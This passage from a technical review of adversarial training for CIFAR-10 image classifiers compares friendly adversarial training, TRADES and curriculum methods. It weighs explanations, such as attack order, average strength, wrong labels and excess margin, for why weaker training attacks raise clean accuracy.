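Clean accuracy barely moved, while AutoAttack accuracy rose by almost six points. Mądry and colleagues and the FAT experiments both used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and DAT used 1 × 10⁻⁴. A researcher who compared DAT with standard training at 5 × 10⁻⁴ could therefore mistake an effect of weight decay for a failure of the method, or the reverse.

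Standard adversarial training with FAT's weight decay and a well-chosen checkpoint reached 48.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, 4.7 points above the model released by Mądry and colleagues. Raising the weight decay added another 3.5 points. Neither change weakens the training attack or lowers clean accuracy by more than about a point.

FAT benefits from better settings too. Basic FAT had 46.13% accuracy under PGD-20 in the original paper, but about 56% under PGD-10 in Pang and colleagues' runs, with clean accuracy roughly one point lower. The networks and attacks differ slightly, but not enough to explain a ten-point gap. Training settings evidently matter far more to robustness than whether a team uses FAT.

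Clean accuracy also depends on how batch normalization is set while the attack is running. Most of these networks use it to rescale each layer's outputs. The network can compute the scaling from the current batch (training mode) or use stored averages (evaluation mode). Switching to evaluation mode raised the clean accuracy of the standard WRN-34-10 from 86.07% to 87.38% and lowered its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3 points. Compared with early stopping on the same network, the switch gave more than half the gain in clean accuracy with about an eighth of the loss in robustness. On ResNet-18, it raised both clean and AutoAttack accuracy.

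With better settings, conventional training beats both released models on their own architecture:

| WRN-34-10 | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ATES (P-SAT) | 86.84 | 50.72 |
| Standard training, evaluation mode | 87.38 | 51.93 |
| FAT, released model | 84.52 | 53.51 |
| TRADES, retrained | 85.49 | 53.94 |

The TRADES figures are means over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.24 on clean images and 0.10 under AutoAttack. According to Pang and colleagues, this model differs from the original TRADES only in weight decay. It is more accurate than FAT by about one point on clean images and by 0.4 points under AutoAttack.

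The leaderboard positions of FAT and ATES are not evidence that weakening the attack helps. In late 2020, FAT ranked second among the published CIFAR-10 models that Pang and colleagues listed without extra data, and changing the weight decay was enough to put TRADES ahead of it. That result does not show that early stopping makes a model worse, because FAT and ATES might improve with the same settings.

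### Newer matched comparisons

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), the most recent controlled benchmark, tests the broader idea that attacks that need little compute can replace strong ones, but it omits FAT, ATES, CAT and DAT. It reimplements more than twenty methods in a single codebase. Most of them train against a single gradient step instead of a multi-step attack. For CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao trained a ResNet-18 with each method for 100 epochs, using the same optimizer and no extra data. They chose checkpoints on 1,000 held-out training images and averaged the results over three runs.

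They report results for standard adversarial training with and without weight averaging, which means evaluating a running average of the model's weights over training. The table shows both results, in percent, and those of three of the stronger fast methods.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.35 | 46.74 | 44.33 | 2.4 |
| Standard, weight averaging | 82.36 | 54.28 | 50.49 | 3.8 |
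| LIET | 80.68 | 56.12 | 49.99 | 6.1 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 54.78 | 50.10 | 4.7 |
| GAT | 85.10 | 53.98 | 49.15 | 4.8 |

LIET beats standard training with weight averaging by 1.8 points under PGD-20 but trails it by 0.5 under AutoAttack. Any comparison of FAT that stops at PGD-20 could miss the same reversal. Across the benchmark, seventeen fast methods lose at least 4.6 points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack, more than either version of standard training. Weak training attacks thus seem to be associated with inflated PGD accuracy, although many of these methods also change the loss or the attack's starting point.

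Much like FAT, GAT trades some robustness for higher clean accuracy. Compared with standard training with weight averaging, it gained 2.7 points on clean images and lost 1.3 points under AutoAttack, in about 40% of the training time. FAT is therefore no longer distinctive in offering higher clean accuracy and less computation. A matched test would have to include methods like GAT as well as TRADES.

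In the experiments by Pang and colleagues, weight averaging had a larger effect than any stopping rule, raising AutoAttack accuracy by 6.2 points and lowering clean accuracy by 3.0. Two studies of the same attack could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one used weight averaging only for its baseline and the other only for its new method.

### What the leaderboard leaders rely on

On the 2021 CIFAR-10 leaderboard, FAT ranked 30th and ATES 38th. The leading model, a very large network (WRN-70-16) trained with extra data, had 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.56% robust accuracy. Even among models that used only the CIFAR-10 training set and a WRN-34-10, AWP reached 85.36% clean accuracy and 56.17% under AutoAttack, well ahead of FAT on both.

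By about 2024, the best robust accuracy had passed 70%. A copy of the leaderboard from that time, preserved in a data-extraction query on Nicholas Carlini's website, has these two models at the top:

| Entry | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Principles | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| Better Diffusion Models | WRN-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Both trained on an additional 50 million synthetic images. RobustBench lists them as using no extra data because it does not count synthetic images as extra data. Later entries may have overtaken them. In 2026, Pan and Yao wrote that leading models increasingly relied on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. They warned that sets this large may blur the boundary between training and test data and make robustness estimates too optimistic.

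These models improved on both the clean and robust accuracy of older ones, which was the goal of FAT, but they used more data and larger networks. Generated data also changes the problem FAT was meant to help with. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) compared 400-epoch training runs on CIFAR-10. Without generated data, the best checkpoints came at epochs 86 and 88. With 20 million generated images, the best model came at the end of training, and choosing an earlier checkpoint made little difference.

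Attack early stopping might still raise clean accuracy when training uses generated data, and the loss of robustness could be smaller or larger there. No matched test appears to have settled this.

### A better trade-off or a different point on it

A method improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy if it gives higher robust accuracy than the alternatives at the same clean accuracy. If an existing control, such as the TRADES weight β, could produce the same pair of accuracies, the method only moves along the trade-off curve. The controlled tests suggest that basic FAT only moves along the curve, because early stopping gave higher clean accuracy and lower AutoAttack accuracy than the full attack in every run.

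The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy depends on the network. With early stopping, ResNet-18 lost 0.5 to 0.8 points of accuracy under AutoAttack for each point of clean accuracy gained, while WRN-34-10 lost 0.9 to 1.3. If a user values clean and robust accuracy equally, early stopping helped the small network but made almost no difference to the large one.

It is still uncertain whether adjusting β trades clean accuracy for robustness at a worse rate than early stopping does. The TRADES model with β = 1 had 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under PGD-20, and AutoAttack would almost certainly lower the second figure. The early-stopped WRN-34-10 with the last schedule had 88.81% clean accuracy and 49.81% under AutoAttack, so it appears better on both. But that TRADES model used the lower weight decay. At the usual β = 6, raising the weight decay added 2.3 points under AutoAttack,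 and the same gain at β = 1 could lift TRADES above the early-stopped model in robust accuracy.

The strongest evidence for FAT comes from the ARoW experiments in the previous section. The early-stopped version beat ordinary ARoW with the lowest penalty weight on both clean and AutoAttack accuracy. But early stopping had almost no effect on TRADES in the same study.

On WRN-34-10, P-SAT also beat Sitawarin and colleagues' own standard training on both measures. P-SAT's schedule ends with the full attack on every image, whereas FAT's attack on fragile images was still short at the end of Pang and colleagues' runs. This difference could explain why P-SAT kept its robustness on the large network, but not why it lost some on the small one.

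On this evidence, FAT mostly trades robustness for clean accuracy. It may lose somewhat less robustness for the same gain in clean accuracy than lowering a penalty weight does, but the published comparisons are too uneven to establish that. The claim of higher clean accuracy at equal robustness holds approximately under PGD and fails under AutoAttack for the basic method.

A decisive test would vary β and τ together instead of comparing one FAT model with one TRADES model. It would train TRADES with every combination of β = 1, 2, 4 and 6 and τ = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, keeping the network, training schedule, training budget, weight decay and batch normalization mode fixed. At τ = 10, the ten-step attack runs in full, so those four models trace the ordinary TRADES curve. The test would select each model's checkpoint on a validation set and evaluate it with AutoAttack.

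Early stopping would improve the trade-off if the models with a small τ had higher AutoAttack accuracy than the ordinary curve at the same clean accuracy. If they fell on the curve, τ would be another way to set β, possibly with less computation. Five runs of each setting should be enough to detect an advantage of half a point. The largest standard deviation that Pang and colleagues measured for TRADES under AutoAttack was 0.24 points, which gives the difference between two five-run averages a standard error of about 0.15 points.

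## Why weaker training attacks raise clean accuracy

There are four main explanations for why weaker training attacks recover clean accuracy. Experiments rarely separate them because most change several things at once. On common networks such as ResNet-18, the evidence best fits the simplest explanation, that a model facing weaker attacks on average loses less clean accuracy and gains less robustness. Starting with weak attacks and finishing with strong ones seems to help further on networks that are hard to train.

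| Explanation | Claim | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Weak attacks early in training give the model a better starting point | Weak-to-strong training beats the same attacks in reverse |
| Average strength | Only the average strength of the attacks matters | A constant, weaker attack does as well as a curriculum |
| Wrong labels | Full attacks turn fragile images into mislabelled ones | Sparing fragile images helps more than sparing random ones |
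| Excess margin | Full attacks push the decision boundary further away than robustness requires | Limiting the margin raises clean accuracy even if the attack stays strong |

### Order

The best case for order is that a strong attack makes it hard for training to get started. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate the loss with a model that has one weight θ and one input, x = 1. The loss is log(1 + e^(θx)), so training should make θ negative. An attacker who can change x by up to ε raises the loss to

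$$\log\big(1+e^{\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|}\big)$$

Most networks start with weights near zero. When θ is just below zero, the slope of this loss is (1 − ε)/2. The slope is 0.5 without an attack and 0.2 with ε = 0.6, so the attack makes training move θ away from zero less than half as fast. With ε = 1.2 the slope is −0.1, which pushes θ back to zero, where the model gives the same output for every input. Liu and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers, a constant output minimizes the loss once the budget is large enough.

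The proof does not cover deep networks, so they tracked ResNet-18 models through their first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10. With larger attack budgets, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved less and the training error fell more slowly. Training sometimes gets stuck permanently. ReLU units can "die", outputting zero for every training image, and adversarial training favours dead units because an attack cannot change their output. If a whole layer dies, the network gives the same output for every training image.

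By the end of training, the effect on the gradients had reversed, so larger budgets left larger gradients. The loss also curved more sharply around the final weights when the budget was larger. This late difficulty is a reason to weaken the attack in general, not only at the start.

Liu and colleagues then compared a constant budget of 8/255 with budgets that rose gradually to that value, either linearly or along a cosine curve. They trained for 200 epochs and tested the final models. The table shows accuracies in percent, converted from their error rates. VGG is an older convolutional design. The APGD attacks ran for 100 steps.

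| Network | Budget | Clean | PGD-10 | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Constant | 71.75 | 43.78 | 41.82 | 41.35 |
| VGG | Cosine | 74.94 | 43.94 | 42.17 | 41.12 |
| VGG | Linear | 76.44 | 43.91 | 42.26 | 41.61 |
| ResNet-18 | Constant | 81.38 | 45.00 | 42.74 | 43.40 |
| ResNet-18 | Cosine | 81.57 | 46.05 | 43.84 | 44.23 |
| ResNet-18 | Linear | 81.45 | 46.54 | 44.31 | 44.55 |

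On VGG, the linear schedule raised clean accuracy by 4.7 points and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. On ResNet-18, clean accuracy barely changed, while robust accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points. Some of that rise may come from reduced robust overfitting, since the tests used the final models instead of the best checkpoints.

The ResNet-18 result agrees with the short budget warm-ups in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, which also had little effect. VGG gained much more, and size alone does not explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues note that their ResNet-18 has fewer parameters. A gradual start may mainly help architectures that are hard to train with a strong attack. DAT's large gain in clean accuracy on an eight-layer network and its drop on a WideResNet would fit this pattern.

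A rising budget is also smaller on average than a constant one, so average attack strength could still explain the VGG result. Earlier evidence on the order of attacks is mixed. Wang and colleagues made a model more robust by using FGSM for the first 20 epochs, but Cai and colleagues' curriculum, when used without quantization, made CIFAR-10 models less robust than standard training did.

A similar effect appears when training perturbs a network's weights instead of its inputs. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), perturbations that grew from zero gave better accuracy under weight noise than constant ones, and the advantage increased with the noise. The paper attributes this to very small gradients in the early epochs, much as Liu and colleagues do. However, the final strength and the length of the warm-up were both tuned, and weight noise is a different problem from an attack on images.

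Two theoretical results help explain why adversarial training is difficult, but neither settles whether the order of weak and strong attacks matters. *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that adversarial training amplifies the influence of inputs with large gradients and makes the weights more likely to oscillate. Weakening the attack at any stage might reduce both effects. Deng and colleagues found that smaller input values make the loss more regular for a two-layer network with random weights. But they shrank the perturbation budget in proportion to the inputs, so the attack was no weaker relative to the image.

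### A theory of curriculum training

Shi and Liu (2024), in *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training*, try to explain directly why the order of attacks matters. They treat the altered images at each update as a new dataset. Their bound on the final model's expected loss under attack has three parts: the average training loss over all updates, a complexity term that shrinks with more data and updates, and a term proportional to

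$$J=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}t\,W(P_{t-1},P_t)$$

Here T is the number of updates and P_t is the distribution of altered images at update t. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of images would have to move to become the other. J is small if the altered images change little between updates, and late changes add more to it than early ones.

Early in training, the model changes quickly, and so do the images that fool it. A small budget limits how far these images can move, so Shi and Liu recommend starting with a small budget and using a larger one when the model has nearly converged. In their experiments, FAT had a lower J than standard adversarial training for both ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

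Their recommendation comes from rewriting the distance between successive datasets in terms of their distances from the clean images:

$$W(P_{t-1},P_t)=W(P_t,P)+k_{t-1}\,W(P_{t-1},P)$$

P is the distribution of clean images. The coefficient k lies between −1 and 1 and approaches −1 as the altered images stop changing. Since the distance from the clean images roughly equals the budget, Shi and Liu can examine how each budget affects J. A smaller budget at update t lowers J whenever k_t is greater than −t/(t + 1).

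By the hundredth update, that threshold is already −0.99. The rule favours a smaller budget at nearly every stage unless the altered images have almost stopped changing. This fits an explanation based on the average strength of the attacks at least as well as one based on their order.

The rule also treats k_t as fixed, although k_t changes with the budget. Suppose the altered images change only once, jumping from clean images to the full budget ε. A jump halfway through training adds about ε/2 to J, a jump at the first update adds almost nothing, and a constant full budget adds nothing. A curriculum therefore lowers J only if calmer early training reduces J by more than the rise in the budget increases it.

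The theory assumes that the model and its loss change at a limited rate and that the attack reaches the inner maximum. By design, FAT stops short of that maximum on fragile images. Shi and Liu also treat every curriculum as a way to control the budget, but CAT, DAT and FAT normally keep the budget fixed and change how the attack searches within it.

Their bound concerns robust error, so it cannot explain higher clean accuracy. In the matched runs of *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, FAT was less robust under AutoAttack than standard adversarial training, so a lower J evidently did not make up for whatever robustness FAT lost by using weaker attacks.

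### Average strength

On this explanation, a curriculum helps simply because its attacks are weak for part of training. The best evidence is that FAT's gain does not require a preset schedule. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* reports higher clean accuracy for models trained with a small, fixed τ. But fixing τ removes only the hand-made schedule, because the attack still takes more steps as the model improves.

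By a rough calculation, average attack strength could also explain the small effect of warming up the budget. Adversarial training at a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network by 7.9 points, or about one point per unit of budget if accuracy falls linearly. A 20-epoch warm-up in a 110-epoch run lowers the average budget from 8 to 7.3, so clean accuracy should rise by about 0.7 points. The WRN-34-10 in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* gained 0.7 points. The close match is partly luck, since the ResNet-18 gained only 0.3 points, but a much larger gain would have been better evidence that the order of the budgets matters.

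A longer weak phase had a larger effect in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024). The paper tests two methods, MWPB and SDWPB, that give each image its own perturbation budget. In one version of each, training used a budget of 4/255 until epoch 80, then switched to the individual budgets. This raised clean accuracy from 84.39% to 86.85% for MWPB and from 83.09% to 86.02% for SDWPB. The reported robust accuracies also rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

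A weaker average attack should raise clean accuracy but also make the model less robust, yet its robustness did not change. The stronger attacks after epoch 80 may have restored robustness without removing all of the clean gain. P-SAT, which also ends with the full attack, kept its robustness on a WRN-34-10, while FAT did not. Clean accuracy may therefore depend largely on the average attack strength, and robustness more on the strength late in training.

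None of these experiments compares a curriculum with the same attacks in another order. A suitable test would be to train three copies of a network for 100 epochs each. The attack budget would rise steadily from 0 to 8/255 for the first copy, fall steadily from 8/255 to 0 for the second, and stay at 4/255 for the third. All three would have the same average budget and learning rates.

Each copy would then train for another 20 epochs at 8/255. Without this shared final phase, the copy with the falling budget would finish on nearly clean images and might lose its robustness. If order matters, the copy with the rising budget should have the highest clean accuracy at equal AutoAttack accuracy. If only average strength matters, the three should perform about equally. Running the test on both VGG and ResNet-18 would show whether order matters only for networks that struggle to train.

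### Full attacks as wrong labels

FAT's cross-over argument suggests that a full attack can act like a labelling mistake. Suppose an attack changes a photograph of a bird until the network's late layers represent it as a deer. The label is still "bird", so training teaches the network to answer "bird" when it detects features of a deer. This could lower its accuracy on clean photographs of deer.

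The three-pixel example from the first section shows how much early stopping might help. Under the loss used there, the size of the push on the score equals the probability the model gives to the wrong class. That probability is 0.05 on the clean image, 0.65 at step 3, where the friendly attack stops, and 0.86 at step 4. The push is about a third larger under the full attack than under the friendly one, so early stopping weakens the conflicting signal but leaves most of it.

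Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) provide theoretical support for sparing difficult images. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, they prove that linear and general nonlinear models generalize worse when trained on hard examples than on easy ones, and that the gap grows with the budget. This fits the finding that FAT's lead in clean accuracy widened at larger training budgets. But an image can be hard for many reasons, such as an unusual viewpoint, so the result does not show that hard examples act as wrong labels.

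Clean accuracy may also depend on which images receive the weaker attack. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that some examples contribute mainly to accuracy and others mainly to robustness. If so, two training runs with the same average attack strength could produce different models, contrary to the average-strength explanation.

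The labels are probably not wrong in a literal sense. If classes lie more than twice the budget apart, as Li and Li assume, their memorizing classifier from the first section fits every possible attack on the training set:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is within } \varepsilon \text{ of training image } x_i\\ f_{\mathrm{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here f_clean is an ordinary classifier. The combination stays accurate on new clean images, so fitting full-strength attacks does not have to reduce clean accuracy. Li and Li also prove that a two-layer convolutional network learns such a solution on simplified data. If full-strength attacks do act as wrong labels on real networks, the conflict must come from the features those networks use, and a different network might avoid it.

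In ordinary training, a network that memorizes wrong labels tends to do worse on test data. If full attacks have the same effect, milder attacks should also reduce robust overfitting, the late decline in robust accuracy. Hameed and Buesser, in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, note that some researchers attribute this decline to training images with a large loss and others to those with a small loss.

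They also point out that common remedies for robust overfitting, such as stopping training early or perturbing the weights, lower clean accuracy further. This is hard to reconcile with the wrong-label explanation, because if wrong labels caused both the overfitting and the loss of clean accuracy, a remedy that reduces memorization should help with both. The two problems therefore seem to have at least partly different causes.

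The AutoAttack results raise a similar problem, because removing wrong labels should improve a model in general, yet early stopping lowered AutoAttack accuracy in the matched runs. Full attacks on fragile images evidently improve robustness, even if they also reduce clean accuracy.

Those runs used the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy, so they do not show whether FAT reduces the later decline. Comparing the best and final checkpoints for several fixed values of τ would show this.

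A researcher could test whether the gain in clean accuracy comes from avoiding wrong labels or from lower average attack strength by shuffling the attack lengths. For each batch, they would compute how many steps FAT gives each image, then randomly reassign those numbers among the images. The average number of steps and its growth over training would match FAT's, but fragile images would no longer tend to get shorter attacks. Losing the gain would mean it depended on sparing fragile images, while keeping it would make average strength the better explanation.

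### More margin than the budget requires

A model needs to keep its decision boundary at least ε away from an image to resist every attack within the budget. Extra distance may take space from other classes without making the model more robust at ε. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training unnecessarily increases the margin in certain adversarial directions, which they say reduces accuracy.

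The cross-entropy loss can cause this because it rewards confidence as well as correct answers. In the three-pixel example, changing every pixel by one unit in the worst direction lowers the score by 0.6. If training continues until the model gives the correct class a probability of 90% at the edge of a budget of 8, the score there must be 2.2, so the attacker would need another 3.7 units to reach the boundary. The margin is then 11.7 units, nearly 50% larger than the budget requires.

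Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), discourages such margins without weakening the attack. It adds a third term to the TRADES loss. With x′ for the image that PGD returns, *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* gives the loss as

$$L(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)+\gamma\,L\big(f(x+2(x'-x)),\,\hat y\big)$$

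The helper example, x + 2(x′ − x), lies in the same direction from the clean image x as the adversarial example x′, but twice as far away. If the attack moves a pixel by 8, the helper moves it by 16. The helper's label ŷ is the class that an ordinarily trained network assigns to x′, which is often wrong for the clean image. The model learns to keep the correct label at 8 and switch to ŷ by 16, so the boundary should fall between the two.

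The code repository *Helper-based Adversarial Training* lists 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and includes an AutoAttack script for measuring robust accuracy. The next table compares these accuracies, in percent, with earlier ResNet-18 results from other groups.

| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.52 | 48.51 |
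| TRADES | 82.41 | 49.63 |
| FAT, τ rising at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 46.60 |
| HAT | 84.90 | 49.08 |

HAT gained about 2.5 points of clean accuracy over TRADES and lost 0.6 points of robust accuracy. Since HAT keeps the attack at full strength, neither the order of the attacks nor their average strength predicts this gain. But the models come from different codebases, and the example command in the HAT repository sets the TRADES penalty weight to 2.5, well below the usual 6. A lower weight raises clean accuracy even without helper examples.

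The labels from the ordinarily trained network could also be responsible, because they carry some of what that network has learned about clean images. A fair test would be to train TRADES with a weight of 2.5 in three ways: without helpers, with helpers, and with the ordinary network's labels on clean images instead of helpers. The results would support the margin explanation only if the version with helpers did better than both of the others.

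Excess margin is a less natural explanation for FAT's higher clean accuracy. FAT weakens the attack only on images where the attack can fool the model, and these have a margin smaller than ε. On images with a margin of ε or more, every attack step fails, so FAT trains at full strength and continues to reward extra margin. If excess margin were the main problem, a training scheme should weaken the attack on these images and keep it at full strength on the others.

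The explanation could still apply indirectly, if correcting a fragile image at full strength moves the boundary too far from its neighbours. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) connects the two ideas by arguing that overly wide margins cause heavy cross-over between clean and adversarial examples. This could be tested by measuring the distance from test images to the boundary, where a FAT model should have fewer images with margins far above ε than a standard model, not just more images with margins below it.
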